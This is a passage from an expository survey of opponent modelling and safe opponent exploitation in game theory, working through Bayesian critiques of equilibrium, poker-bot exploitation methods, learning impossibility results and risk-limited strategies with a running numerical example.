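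The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended an even purer version in the same year in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982). He treats other people as part of the outside world, much like traffic or the weather. Their actions are states of the world, and the only proper way to complete a payoff matrix is to add the player's probabilities for them. On this view, game theory is the branch of decision theory in which the uncertain states are choices made by people who reason the same way.

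Spohn also criticized a popular argument for equilibrium that differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Suppose a public theory recommends one rational strategy to each player. Each player can use the theory to work out what the other will do, so unless the two strategies are best responses to each other, at least one player has reason to depart from the recommendation. Spohn accepted that if a theory recommends exactly one strategy to each player, the pair must be an equilibrium, but pointed out that reason alone might not narrow the choice to one. Spohn also objected that everyone admits maximin gives absurd advice in many other decisions, and that its defenders must supply a principle for when to use it.

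Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that rejecting solution concepts means "throwing away an important piece of information": that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In the running game this information is less useful than it sounds, because common knowledge of rationality alone rules out none of the four actions. A row player who has watched the column player choose L 60% of the time also has direct evidence against the equilibrium forecast.

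Harsanyi's second point has held up better than his first. He argued that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect full rationality from each other. Some of the poker programs described below do this by using equilibrium play as their initial model of an unknown opponent.

The exchange continued with a one-page *Reply to Professor Harsanyi* and then Harsanyi's *Rejoinder to Professors Kadane and Larkey*. One worry is that the Bayesian position leads to a regress, because the column player's choice depends on what they expect the row player to do, and so on. A Bayesian can answer that the row player may have opinions about all of this, but in a single round only the resulting probability of L affects the payoff. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, credits Kadane and Larkey with showing that rational players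 can use all their evidence about each other and still not reach a Nash equilibrium.

A later school of risk analysts takes the opponent's reasoning into account without assuming equilibrium. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes a method in which an analyst solves the problem from the opponent's side, using a probability distribution over everything unknown, to get a distribution over the opponent's actions. In the running game, the column player does better with L if they expect T less than 40% of the time. If the row player thinks the column player's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 60%, L has probability 0.5, because half of that range lies below 40%. T then earns 0.5 on average.

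### Counting actions

When the same two people play many rounds, the simplest model of the opponent is a tally. The row player starts with an imaginary count for each of the column player's actions, adds one whenever the column player uses that action, and treats each action's share of the total as its probability. The starting counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Higher starting counts express more confidence, so new observations change the estimate less.

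Suppose the row player starts with counts of 2 for L and 3 for R, which represent a weak belief that the column player is playing the equilibrium strategy. After ten rounds with six L's and four R's, the counts are 8 and 7, so the estimated probability of L is 8/15, or about 53%. The expected payoff is then 3 × 8/15 − 1 = 0.6 for T and about −0.07 for B, so the row player chooses T.

The row player would have switched to T after a single L, which brings the counts to 3 and 3. Equilibrium beliefs leave the row player indifferent, so the first observation is enough to make the row player choose T or B outright. This does no harm against a column player who is at equilibrium, since every row earns 0.2 there, but it makes the row player very easy to predict.

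To choose a reply for a single round, the row player needs only the average of the distribution over the column player's strategies. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that a strategy earns the same against a distribution over opponent strategies as against the average of that distribution. If the column player is equally likely to be someone who chooses L 80% of the time or someone who chooses it 40% of the time, T earns 1.4 against the first and 0.2 against the second. The average is 0.8, which is what T earns against a player who chooses L 60% of the time. Over many rounds, the spread of the distribution also matters, because it determines how quickly new evidence changes the average.

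Best-responding to a tally is essentially fictitious play, so it also ignores the order of the opponent's moves. A column player who repeats L, R, L, R, R forever plays L 40% of the time, so the tally looks like an equilibrium player's. A row player who spotted the cycle would earn 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, an average of 1.4 a round.

Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, proposes running two tests before trying to exploit an opponent. One compares the opponent's action frequencies with the equilibrium frequencies. The other counts runs, unbroken stretches of the same action, to check whether the choices look independent from round to round. When applied to 50-round records of rock paper scissors from 500 people, the combined test rejected random play for 195 of them, including 168 for whom only the runs test rejected it.

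### Hidden cards

In poker, a player often never learns which cards the opponent held. Ganzfried and Sun illustrate this problem with a small game. Two players each put $1 in the pot. The first player gets a king or a jack with equal chance and bets either $10 or $1. The second player always holds a queen and can call or fold. Calling a $10 bet wins $11 against a jack and loses $11 against a king, while folding loses $1.

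Suppose the first player bets big half the time. If those bets are all made with kings, the second player should always fold a queen to a big bet, and if they are all made with jacks, the second player should always call with it. The record of bets is the same in both cases, so the second player can't tell from it which reply is right.

The tally fails when the card stays hidden, because the second player doesn't know which count to raise. Suppose the second player starts with a count of one for each bet size with each card, and so estimates that the opponent bets big half the time with either card. If the second player sees a big bet and then a king, the estimate for kings rises to 2/3 and the estimate for jacks stays at 1/2. If the card stays hidden, it was equally likely to be a king or a jack, so both estimates rise to 7/12. With these starting counts, the two estimates remain equal however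 many hidden hands follow. The second player therefore gives a king an even chance after every big bet and calls, expecting to break even. Against someone who bets big only with kings, each of those calls loses $11.

Ganzfried and Sun assume that the cards and payoffs stay hidden until the match is over, and give an exact method for the update. In ordinary poker a call reveals the card, so the player above would soon notice the mistake. The opposite mistake can last much longer, because if a player wrongly thinks that every big bet means a king, they will fold every time and never see the jacks.

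### Starting from equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, applied these ideas to two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁸ possible states. Their method, deviation-based best response, works as follows:

1. Before the match, compute an approximate equilibrium.
2. Play an approximate equilibrium for the first 1,000 hands and record how often the opponent takes each action after each sequence of bets.
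3. Blend these counts with the equilibrium frequencies, which get the weight of five imaginary hands. If p is the equilibrium probability of an action and the opponent has taken it c times in n chances, the estimate is (5p + c) / (5 + n).
4. Turn the estimates into a full strategy by assuming that the opponent stays as close to equilibrium as the record allows.
5. Play a best response to that strategy, and recompute it every 50 hands.

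The fourth step estimates which hidden cards the opponent holds when taking each action. Suppose the equilibrium strategy raises half the time in some position and the opponent raises only 30% of the time. Many different sets of hands could produce that 30%. The method assumes that the opponent raises with the best hands, so it removes the weakest hands from the equilibrium strategy's raises until the rate falls to 30%. Ganzfried and Sandholm consider this a cautious guess, because a strategy near equilibrium is usually hard to exploit.

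The program won more than an equilibrium program did against all seven weak opponents in the test. But against one that always raised, its win rate first fell for several hundred hands. In hand 1,006, the program raised with only a ten-high hand on the last round of betting. It had rarely made such raises while playing the equilibrium strategy in the first 1,000 hands, so it had almost no record of how this opponent responded to them. It instead estimated the response from the equilibrium strategy, which folds weak hands there. The opponent raised again, as always, and the program lost a large pot.

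### When a model converges to the truth

If the opponent's strategy never changes, the frequencies of their visible actions approach the true probabilities. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that when cards are hidden, methods that had worked well in experiments can fail to converge to the true strategy. The best of these methods draws a small number of candidate strategies before the match, updates the probability of each as evidence comes in, and responds to their weighted average. If no weighted average of the candidates equals the true strategy, the model can never converge to it.

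It can fail even when the true strategy is an average of the candidates. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the candidates are:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

Averaging all three candidates gives the true strategy. But when the three actions come up equally often, the evidence favors the candidate whose probabilities for those actions have the largest product. Starting from equal weights, the first candidate is over 600 times as probable as the third after 300 rounds, and its probability eventually approaches 1. The best response is then to play scissors every time, which would gain an average of 0.2 a round if the first candidate were correct. Against the real opponent, this gains nothing on average, and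 anyone who notices can beat it with rock.

Ganzfried's alternative searches the full set of strategies for the single most probable one. This is a convex optimization problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. He proves that the estimate converges to the opponent's true strategy if the prior gives that strategy positive probability, different strategies produce different observations, and play keeps reaching every decision the model covers. Exploiting the opponent can violate the last condition, as it does with the player who always folds to big bets.

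In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, his method averaged 0.573 a hand by the end of 3,000-hand matches against 100 randomly drawn opponents. A best response with full knowledge of each opponent earned 0.576, and the equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent earned 0.173. The conditions favored his method because the opponents never changed and were drawn from the same distribution the model used as its prior.

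### The cost of a wrong model

In the running game, T gains 3 × (q − 0.4) a round over the equilibrium strategy, where q is now the true share of L. For someone who answers a supposed 60% player with T:

| True share of L | T earns | Equilibrium earns | Gain or loss from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.2 | +1.2 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
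| 0% | −1 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

The row player can be off by 20 percentage points before T does worse than equilibrium play. Sampling error is therefore a fairly mild problem against an opponent who doesn't change. Suppose the row player starts with counts of 2 and 3, and the column player picks L 30% of the time. There is about a 15% chance that L comes up five or more times in ten rounds, which would lead the row player to choose T by mistake. The row player would then earn 0.3 less per round than with equilibrium play until further rounds correct the tally. If the true share of L is closer to 40%, the mistake is more likely but the loss is smaller. Ganzfried and Sun prove more generally that a small enough error in the model of the opponent can only cause a small loss.

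Their result doesn't cover an opponent who changes. They mention players who improve or adapt, and players who notice they have looked timid and loosen up without planning to. Others set out to deceive. Sandholm named this the get-taught-and-exploited problem, in which the opponent teaches the row player a pattern and then punishes the response.

Suppose the row player plays the equilibrium mix for 100 rounds, then best-responds to a tally of the column player's L and R choices that started at 2 and 3. The column player picks L in all 100 rounds, and loses no more by doing so than by picking R, because the equilibrium mix earns 0.2 against either. The tally is now 102 to 3, so the row player switches to T, and the column player switches to R. The row player keeps playing T for the 150 rounds it takes to bring the share of L down to 40%. The row player expects to earn 20 in the first 100 rounds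 and loses 150 in the next 150, while equilibrium play would have earned an expected 50 over all 250.

A column player who knows the rule exactly doesn't need the first phase, because they can predict each choice from the tally, as the row player could against fictitious play. The row player then loses 1 every round, while the model's predicted payoff stays at 0.2 or higher.

Ganzfried recommends the test for equilibrium play partly as protection against deceptive opponents. It helps against a strong player who is playing an equilibrium strategy, because the row player then doesn't try to exploit them. But an opponent who plays L 100 times in a row would fail any such test, and the row player would then start exploiting them. Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest exploiting only while the win rate is high, and others use a safer strategy than a full best response.

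A Bayesian can fairly say that the row player's beliefs were at fault, since they left out any strategy that depends on what has happened so far. Suppose the row player had assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a column player who picks L for exactly 100 rounds and R after that. Under the original beliefs, 100 L's in a row had a probability of about 1 in 45,000. After seeing them, the row player would be about 98% sure of facing that player, and would play B in round 101 and win 1. If the row player had also assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a column player who always picks L, the two explanations would be about equally likely. Both predict L in each of the first 100 rounds, so the row player's choice in round 101 depends on the beliefs they started with.

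### Nachbar on predicting and optimizing together

No starting beliefs can prepare a player for every opponent. For any rule that forecasts the column player's next choice from past play, there is a column player who picks L whenever the rule gives L a probability of 1/2 or less, and R otherwise. Against that player, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, uses this example to show that players can hope to predict only some possible opponents, and asks which ones they should prepare for.

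The question matters because Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if two players in an infinitely repeated game each best-respond to their beliefs, and each learns to predict how play will continue, then play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. If open-minded beliefs were enough to guarantee this learning, Bayesian reasoning would lead to equilibrium by itself, and the disagreement between Harsanyi and his critics would mostly disappear.

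Nachbar supposes that each player has a set of ordinary plans for the whole repeated game, such as all plans below some level of complexity. The sets must be neutral, which roughly means that they don't depend on the payoffs, treat both players alike, include some plans without randomization, and still contain a plan after its actions are relabeled. He then requires that players learn to predict any opponent who uses an ordinary plan, and that some ordinary plan be a best response to their beliefs. In matching pennies, rock paper scissors and many other games, no beliefs meet both requirements, however patient the players are. The running game also meets the conditions of his theorem.

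The proof is easy to follow there:

1. Take any ordinary plan for the row player that doesn't randomize.
2. The column player could copy it with the actions relabeled, choosing R whenever the plan says T and L whenever it says B. By neutrality, this is an ordinary plan as well.
3. Against it, the row player loses 1 every round.
4. If the row player's beliefs allow them to learn to predict this opponent, they will eventually foresee the losses and want to do something else. The original plan therefore wasn't a best response to those beliefs.
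5. Randomizing doesn't help. If a randomized plan is a best response, so is every fixed plan that it might carry out, and step 4 has ruled out at least one of those.

Nachbar gives an example in matching pennies. Each player thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin. The obvious best response is to watch the first round and then always play the reply that beats what the other player showed. That plan isn't among the three, so neither player expects it. Suppose both show heads in the first round. The player who wins by matching settles on heads, and the other settles on tails. The matching player sees one head followed by tails forever. Only the fair coin fits that sequence, so this player expects to break even, sees no reason to change, and loses every round after the first.

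Adding more plans to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to the larger set is more complicated still. Nachbar claims only that open-mindedness can't guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail. In fictitious play, for example, each player wrongly assumes that the other ignores the past, yet in matching pennies the long-run frequencies of their moves approach equilibrium.

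The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive equilibrium from Bayesian learning, but much less of one for a player who only wants to beat a particular opponent. The row player can predict every ordinary plan and reply with a plan outside the ordinary set, as happens when the row player uses the tally against someone who picks L 60% of the time. The problem arises when the column player is doing the same.

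### Foster and Young on unknown payoffs

Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) without assuming particular kinds of beliefs. They change the payoffs of matching pennies by small random amounts, drawn once before play begins, and each player knows only their own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational and see everything the other does. Foster and Young show that whatever learning rules the players use, forecasts will be substantially wrong in a share of the rounds that does not shrink to zero.

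Suppose both players forecast well. If one had even a slight reason to prefer heads, that player would show heads for certain. The other would foresee this and reply for certain, the first would foresee the reply, and the cycle of best replies would start again. Accurate forecasts are possible only if both players randomize, and a rational player randomizes only when exactly indifferent between heads and tails. With randomly drawn payoffs, a player is indifferent only if the forecast equals one exact number, and a forecast built from past play will almost never do that.

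This result requires two rational players who are learning about each other, a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and some uncertainty about payoffs. Nachbar's theorem doesn't require the uncertainty, but it does require neutral sets of plans. Neither result applies to a column player whose habit is fixed or drifts for reasons unrelated to the opponent's play, although a drifting habit is harder to learn.

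Against an equally capable opponent, a Bayesian row player can still best-respond to their beliefs, since every belief has a best response, but they can't count on earning what those beliefs predict. They might decide that such an opponent is best described by q = 0.4, which gives all their strategies the same expected payoff. If they also see even a small chance that the column player can work out their probabilities, the equilibrium mix becomes the best response to their beliefs because its worst-case payoff is higher.

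## The view that one should exploit only within a set limit of risk

A row player who believes that the column player picks L 60% of the time can act partly on that belief. Choosing T half the time averages 0.3 a round against that opponent and at least 0 against any other. On this middle view, a player decides how far their worst-case average payoff may fall below the value of the game, then earns as much as possible against their model of the opponent within that limit.

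Game theorists call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. In the running game, each percentage point of T above 40% earns 0.01 more against the 60% player and lowers the floor by 0.02. The best ε-safe strategies against that player are therefore:

| Limit (ε) | Probability of T | Floor | Against 60% L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
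| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |

### The restricted Nash response

In a game as large as poker, finding the best ε-safe strategy directly takes too much computation. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, start instead from how much the player trusts the model of the opponent. In their example, someone has studied an old version of a poker program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way, while the other 25% could be played in any way. To compute a *restricted Nash response*, they solve a modified game in which a hidden chance event forces the opponent to follow the model with probability w and otherwise lets the opponent play freely. At w = 0 the solution is ordinary equilibrium play, and at w = 1 it is a best response to the model.

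In the running game with the 60% model, forced play contributes 0.6w to the overall probability of L, and free play can only increase it. If w is below 2/3, 0.6w is below 0.4, so the column player can use free play to bring the overall probability of L to exactly 0.4, and the row player's only equilibrium strategy is still to choose T with probability 2/5. If w is above 2/3, the overall probability of L exceeds 0.4 whatever the column player does, and the row player should always choose T. At w = 2/3, T earns (2/3)(0.8) + (1/3)(−1) = 0.2, the same as the equilibrium mix, so both are solutions, as is every mix between them.

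Johanson and colleagues prove that any restricted Nash response with w above zero is also a best ε-safe strategy, where ε is its own exploitability:

1. The opponent's free play hurts the player as much as possible, so it pays the player v − ε.
2. Any other ε-safe strategy gets at least v − ε against the same free play.
3. The restricted Nash response is a best response to the whole mixture of forced and free play, so no other strategy earns more in total.
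4. A rival that does at least as well against the free play, and no better in total, can't do better against the model.

In the running game, all the intermediate strategies occur at the single point w = 2/3. Poker has a huge number of decisions that change at different values of w, so the response changes more gradually as w rises. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little profit against the model made the response much less exploitable.

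For their main test they used two-player limit Texas hold'em and seven existing poker programs. They modeled each program, typically from 5 million observed hands, and computed two counter-strategies to it: an approximate best response, and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 a hand. Each counter-strategy then played all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium program. The results are in millibets a hand:

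| Program modeled | Best response: against it | Best response: against all eight | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: against all eight | Equilibrium program: against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
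| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The best responses did badly against programs they weren't built for. Every best response to another program lost to A60, a very weak program. The restricted responses kept much of the profit and mostly avoided these losses. They had an advantage over equilibrium play against the opponents they were built for, or ones with similar weaknesses. But averaged over all the restricted responses and all eight opponents, their score was 56, the same as the equilibrium program's.

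A player can improve on this by choosing among several counter-strategies during a match. Johanson and colleagues gave a learning algorithm four restricted responses to choose from. In 1,000-hand matches against two programs that none of the four had been built to counter, the algorithm won more than the equilibrium program did. When it had four best responses to choose from instead, it did poorly against those two programs.

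A weakness of using a single w is that the player trusts the model equally everywhere, even in situations the player has hardly seen. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, address incomplete data by setting the probability separately at each decision. A player can then trust the model where there are many observations and assume the worst elsewhere, unlike the program that lost a large pot with a ten-high hand.

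### Staking only what the opponent has given away

A fixed limit applies to each round separately, so an opponent who knows the strategy can hold the player below the game's value by the full limit in every round. With a limit of 0.2 in the running game, the column player can hold the row player to 0 per round, so over 1,000 rounds the row player gets 200 less than with equilibrium play. *Safe play* prevents this by keeping the expected total over a repeated game at or above the game's value times the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.

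Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling came close to this in 2004 with a method called safe policy selection, which Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. After each round, the limit rises by however much the player's mix earned above the value of the game against the opponent's action, or falls by the shortfall. The player also adds a small allowance that shrinks over time, such as 1/t in round t. Since the player never risks more than the current limit in a round, the expected total loss can't exceed the sum of the allowances, which is about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. That is less than 0.01 a round but still a loss, so the method is safe only on average over an endless match.

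In their 2011 work on poker, Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without putting the value at risk. They then disproved it themselves. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, drop the allowance, so the limit starts at zero and the player risks only what they have already won in expectation. To win anything to risk, the player needs a gift, which is an opponent's action that gives an equilibrium player more than the value. Their theorem is that safe play can depart from equilibrium if and only if the opponent has a gift to give. (The exception is a trivial game in which every strategy is an equilibrium strategy.)

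If a gift is possible, the player can use the equilibrium strategy that profits from it, wait for the gift, and then risk the surplus. If no gifts are possible, the player earns exactly the game's value in every round of equilibrium play. The first time the player departs from equilibrium, the opponent can push that round's payoff below the value and play an equilibrium strategy from then on, so the player never makes up the shortfall.

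Adding a third column to the running game, one that pays the row player 1 in both rows, shows how the rule works. If the column player chooses it once, the row player has earned 0.8 more than the value. By staking that 0.8, the row player can choose T with probability 0.8, a mix that has a floor of −0.6 and earns 0.6 against the 60% player. If the column player responds with R, the row player's expected total for the two rounds is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is still twice the value, and the row player returns to the equilibrium mix with nothing left to stake. If the column player responds with L, the mix earns 1.4 and the stake grows to 2. The row player can then choose T with certainty in the next round, since T's exploitability is 1.2.

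The rule counts expected winnings because actual winnings include luck. Suppose that in the original two-column game, the row player risks whatever the last draw won beyond the value of the game. In the first round, the row player uses the equilibrium mix and the column player picks R. The row player draws B 60% of the time and wins 1, which seems to leave 0.8 to risk, so the row player chooses T with probability 0.8 in the next round. If the column player picks R again, the expected payoff in that round is −0.6 if the first draw was B and 0.2 if it was T. The expected total over both rounds is 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08, whereas safe play guarantees an expected total of at least 0.4.

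Rock paper scissors has no gifts. Its only equilibrium strategy is to play each action a third of the time, and every action earns 0 against that strategy. Even an opponent who always plays rock gives an equilibrium player nothing, so the rule never allows a departure from equilibrium, although paper would win every round. The original running game has no gifts either, so the row player must accept some risk of ending up below the value of the game to profit from the 60% player.

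Poker opponents can give gifts in many ways, such as by folding the best possible hand. It is harder to count how much they have given away, because that depends on their whole strategy, including what they would have done with cards they weren't dealt. In Jeary and Turrini's version of the rule, the player assumes the opponent used the most damaging strategy consistent with the observed cards and actions, and counts only what that strategy would have given away. The player therefore needs to see the opponent's cards at the end of each hand.

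### Tests in small poker games

Jeary and Turrini ran versions of three of Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods against the same four types of opponent, in Kuhn poker enlarged to six cards or four bet sizes. One opponent plays at random. A second stays close to equilibrium, and a third plays equilibrium itself. The fourth plays at random for 100 hands and then best-responds for 900, which makes it a test of whether an opponent can set a trap. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and they repeated it 40,000 times. With four bet sizes and a nearly exact equilibrium to start from, the average winnings per hand were:

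| Method | Random | Near equilibrium | Random, then best response | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play equilibrium throughout | 0.239 | −0.027 | −0.018 | −0.056 |
| Wait until gifts cover a best response for all remaining hands | 0.321 | −0.027 | −0.029 | −0.056 |
| Best-respond whenever gifts cover one hand of it | 0.445 | −0.018 | −0.007 | −0.055 |
| Stake the gifts in every hand | 0.583 | −0.010 | 0.002 | −0.056 |

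The value of this game to the first player is −0.056, so a small loss isn't a sign of bad play. Equilibrium play collects about 0.29 a hand in gifts from the random opponent, and risking those gifts to exploit it more than doubles the winnings. Even the opponent that changes strategy after 100 hands gave away more than it took back. Waiting to exploit that opponent was worse than never exploiting it, probably because the exploitation came after the change. Jeary and Turrini note that Ganzfried and Sandholm's original version had the same weakness.

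These results are encouraging, but the games are tiny. The random opponent is also unusually easy to exploit, and against the near-equilibrium opponent the best method gained less than 0.02 per hand.

### Starting from an imperfect strategy

Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the larger forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player starts with, a standard they call prime-safety.

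Suppose the row player in the running game starts by choosing T half the time, which has a floor of 0. Each time the column player picks L, this mix earns 0.5, all of which the row player can count as surplus. L is not a gift in the original sense, but it becomes one here because the row player has given up the last 0.2 of the guarantee.

This helps to explain an odd result in the tests. Jeary and Turrini also started from strategies computed for a game with fewer bet sizes and then extended to the full game. A start based on three bet sizes had a floor of −0.118, about twice as far below zero as the value. When the player risked the gifts in every hand, the player won 0.770 a hand from the random opponent with this start, compared with 0.583 with the nearly exact start. But the player lost 0.043 a hand to the opponent who turned, whereas the nearly exact start broke even.

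Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, consider the traditional standard too strict for complex games. They use a related standard, adaptation safety, which requires a strategy to be no more exploitable than the one the player would have used without trying to exploit anyone. In the running game, suppose a row player miscalculates slightly and plays T with probability 1/3, which has a floor of 0. Playing T with probability 1/2 has the same floor but earns 0.3 instead of 0.13 against the 60% player, so the row player can switch to it without becoming more exploitable.

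Ge and colleagues argue that most earlier methods either protected against deceptive opponents or exploited well with an inaccurate model, but not both. Their method, OX-Search, recalculates the strategy during play, and they show that it keeps adaptation safety even when the opponent model is wrong. However, adaptation safety does not ensure a good strategy if the starting strategy is bad, because a player who starts from always playing T meets the standard by continuing to play T.

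### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, calculate the worst case of every strategy immediately before using it. The calculation doesn't involve the opponent model, so a bad model can lose profit but can't break the limit. Their program works as follows:

1. Start with an approximate equilibrium strategy and count the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
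2. Treat a frequency as a real deviation only when a confidence interval puts it more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals allow for repeated checking, so the chance of any false alarm in a match is at most 5%, assuming a fixed opponent.
3. Model the opponent as deviating by the smallest amount the interval allows.
4. Compute restricted responses for several values of w, and find each one's exact exploitability by working out the opponent's best reply in the full game.
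5. Play a response only if its exploitability is within the limit.

The test used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with a risk limit of 0.15 chips a hand. Twelve of the 24 opponents played the equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, and the other twelve deviated slightly from it throughout. The table shows the average gain over the game's value in the last fifth of 800-hand matches.

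| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Equilibrium, with a best response once test hands prove profitable | 0.034 | not checked |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with w fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, checked against the limit | 0.209 | 0.150 |

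The coin toss earned slightly more than Li and Huang's method but was over 13 times as exploitable as the limit allowed. A best response to a player who is almost at equilibrium can be extreme. For example, the row player switches to T after seeing a single L. Using such a response half the time keeps half of its exploitability, whereas a restricted response hedges within each decision.

Fixing w at 0.5 did nearly as well and happened to stay within the limit. In a smaller comparison with six opponents, w = 0.7 earned 0.235 with an exploitability of 0.248, while the checked method with a limit of 0.30 earned 0.234 with an exploitability of 0.254. The check guarantees beforehand that the player will stay within the limit, which a fixed w can't guarantee, but it doesn't seem to find better strategies.

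The guarantee held against opponents designed to defeat it. One opponent played badly until the program began to exploit it, then switched to best responses. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand as a result, compared with 1.25 for the same program without a limit. Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in three games and found no violations. But the program doesn't play safely in Ganzfried and Sandholm's sense, because the limit applies to each hand separately and so allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands.

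In practice the program gave up much more by being cautious about evidence. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time, where equilibrium calls for 10%, requires on the order of 1,000 observations, and an 800-hand match supplies only tens for each group of situations. In a separate run with slightly looser tests, the program acted against only one of the twelve mildly flawed opponents in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders that a best response could exploit for at least 1.30 chips a hand. The program won none of those chips because the situations where the opponents blundered hardly ever came up.

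### What a player can observe within the limit

A player can sometimes steer the game toward the rare situations, but doing so may mean departing from equilibrium. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, calculates how much a player can learn this way within a given limit of risk. *Safe observation capacity* is the greatest weight that any strategy within the limit can put on reaching a chosen situation.

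For example, suppose the row player in the running game learned the column player's choice only after playing T. With the equilibrium mix, the row player would see that choice in 40% of rounds. A limit of 0.2 would allow up to 50%, and seeing every choice would require accepting the full exploitability of 1.2. If the equilibrium strategy never reaches a situation, the capacity starts at zero and at first grows in proportion to the limit, so halving a small limit doubles the number of hands needed. Halving the margin of error multiplies the number of hands by about four, as in ordinary sampling.

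Guo is mainly concerned with poker, where a fold hides the cards. An estimate based only on hands that reach a showdown converges to the wrong answer however much data the player collects. For instance, if a call always leads to a showdown and a fold never does, the opponent's estimated folding rate is zero. With Guo's method, the player continues to the showdown whenever the opponent doesn't fold and the risk limit allows it, then works out the folds by subtraction. If the opponent is expected to hold a weak hand in 50% of deals, and the player sees them call with a weak hand in 10% of deals, they must have folded weak hands in the other 40%.

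In simplified hold'em endgames with an ante of 1 chip and a risk limit of 0.5, Guo gave each method a million hands. Against an opponent who folds too often in the last betting round, public actions alone guaranteed a gain of 0.485 a hand against every opponent consistent with the data. Using 80% of the hands to reveal cards raised the guaranteed gain to 0.692. The actual gain was 0.810, close to the 0.828 that a player with perfect knowledge could earn within the limit. Against an equilibrium opponent, the method found nothing to exploit and kept its starting strategy.

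Guo also built an opponent that folds strong hands too often and weak hands too rarely, in proportions that keep all the public frequencies at their equilibrium levels. No amount of public data is enough to distinguish this opponent from an equilibrium player. With revealed cards, 3,000 hands were enough to detect it in all 100 trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials against an equilibrium player. Exploiting the difference took far more hands. The guaranteed payoff rose from 0.684 after 100,000 hands to 0.794 after ten million, out of a possible 0.815.

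The limit on losses holds against any opponent, but the estimates assume that the opponent's strategy never changes. Few human opponents will play a million hands, let alone play them all the same way.

### Whether the limit is arbitrary

These methods don't determine how large the limit should be. Johanson and colleagues chose 100 millibets, Li and Huang 0.15 chips and Guo 0.5 chips, but other limits would have been just as legitimate. This looks worse in the running game, because no value of w makes an even mix better than both the equilibrium mix and pure T. A Bayesian would say that someone who settles on a limit of 0.2 either trusts the model too much or uses it too little.

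*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) finds a similarly even trade-off in matching pennies. It measures how far a strategy's payoff falls short of a best response to the actual opponent, both when the player's beliefs are right and when they are as wrong as possible. If a win is worth 2 more than a loss, the equilibrium strategy falls short by 1 in both cases, while fully trusting the beliefs falls short by 0 when they are right and 2 when they are as wrong as possible. The two shortfalls of any strategy add up to at least 2, so reducing one raises the other by at least as much, and the trade-off doesn't single out any level of trust as best.

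Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule also involves a choice, although starting from zero seems to avoid the problem. When the column player picks the third column, the row player learns nothing about whether L is more likely than R, and so has no more reason to trust the 60% model than before. Losing the 0.8 would be as bad as losing any other 0.8. The rule suits a player who needs the total to stay above a certain level, such as one who has promised a backer the value of the game. A player who only wants the highest expected total has no reason to treat past winnings differently from other money.

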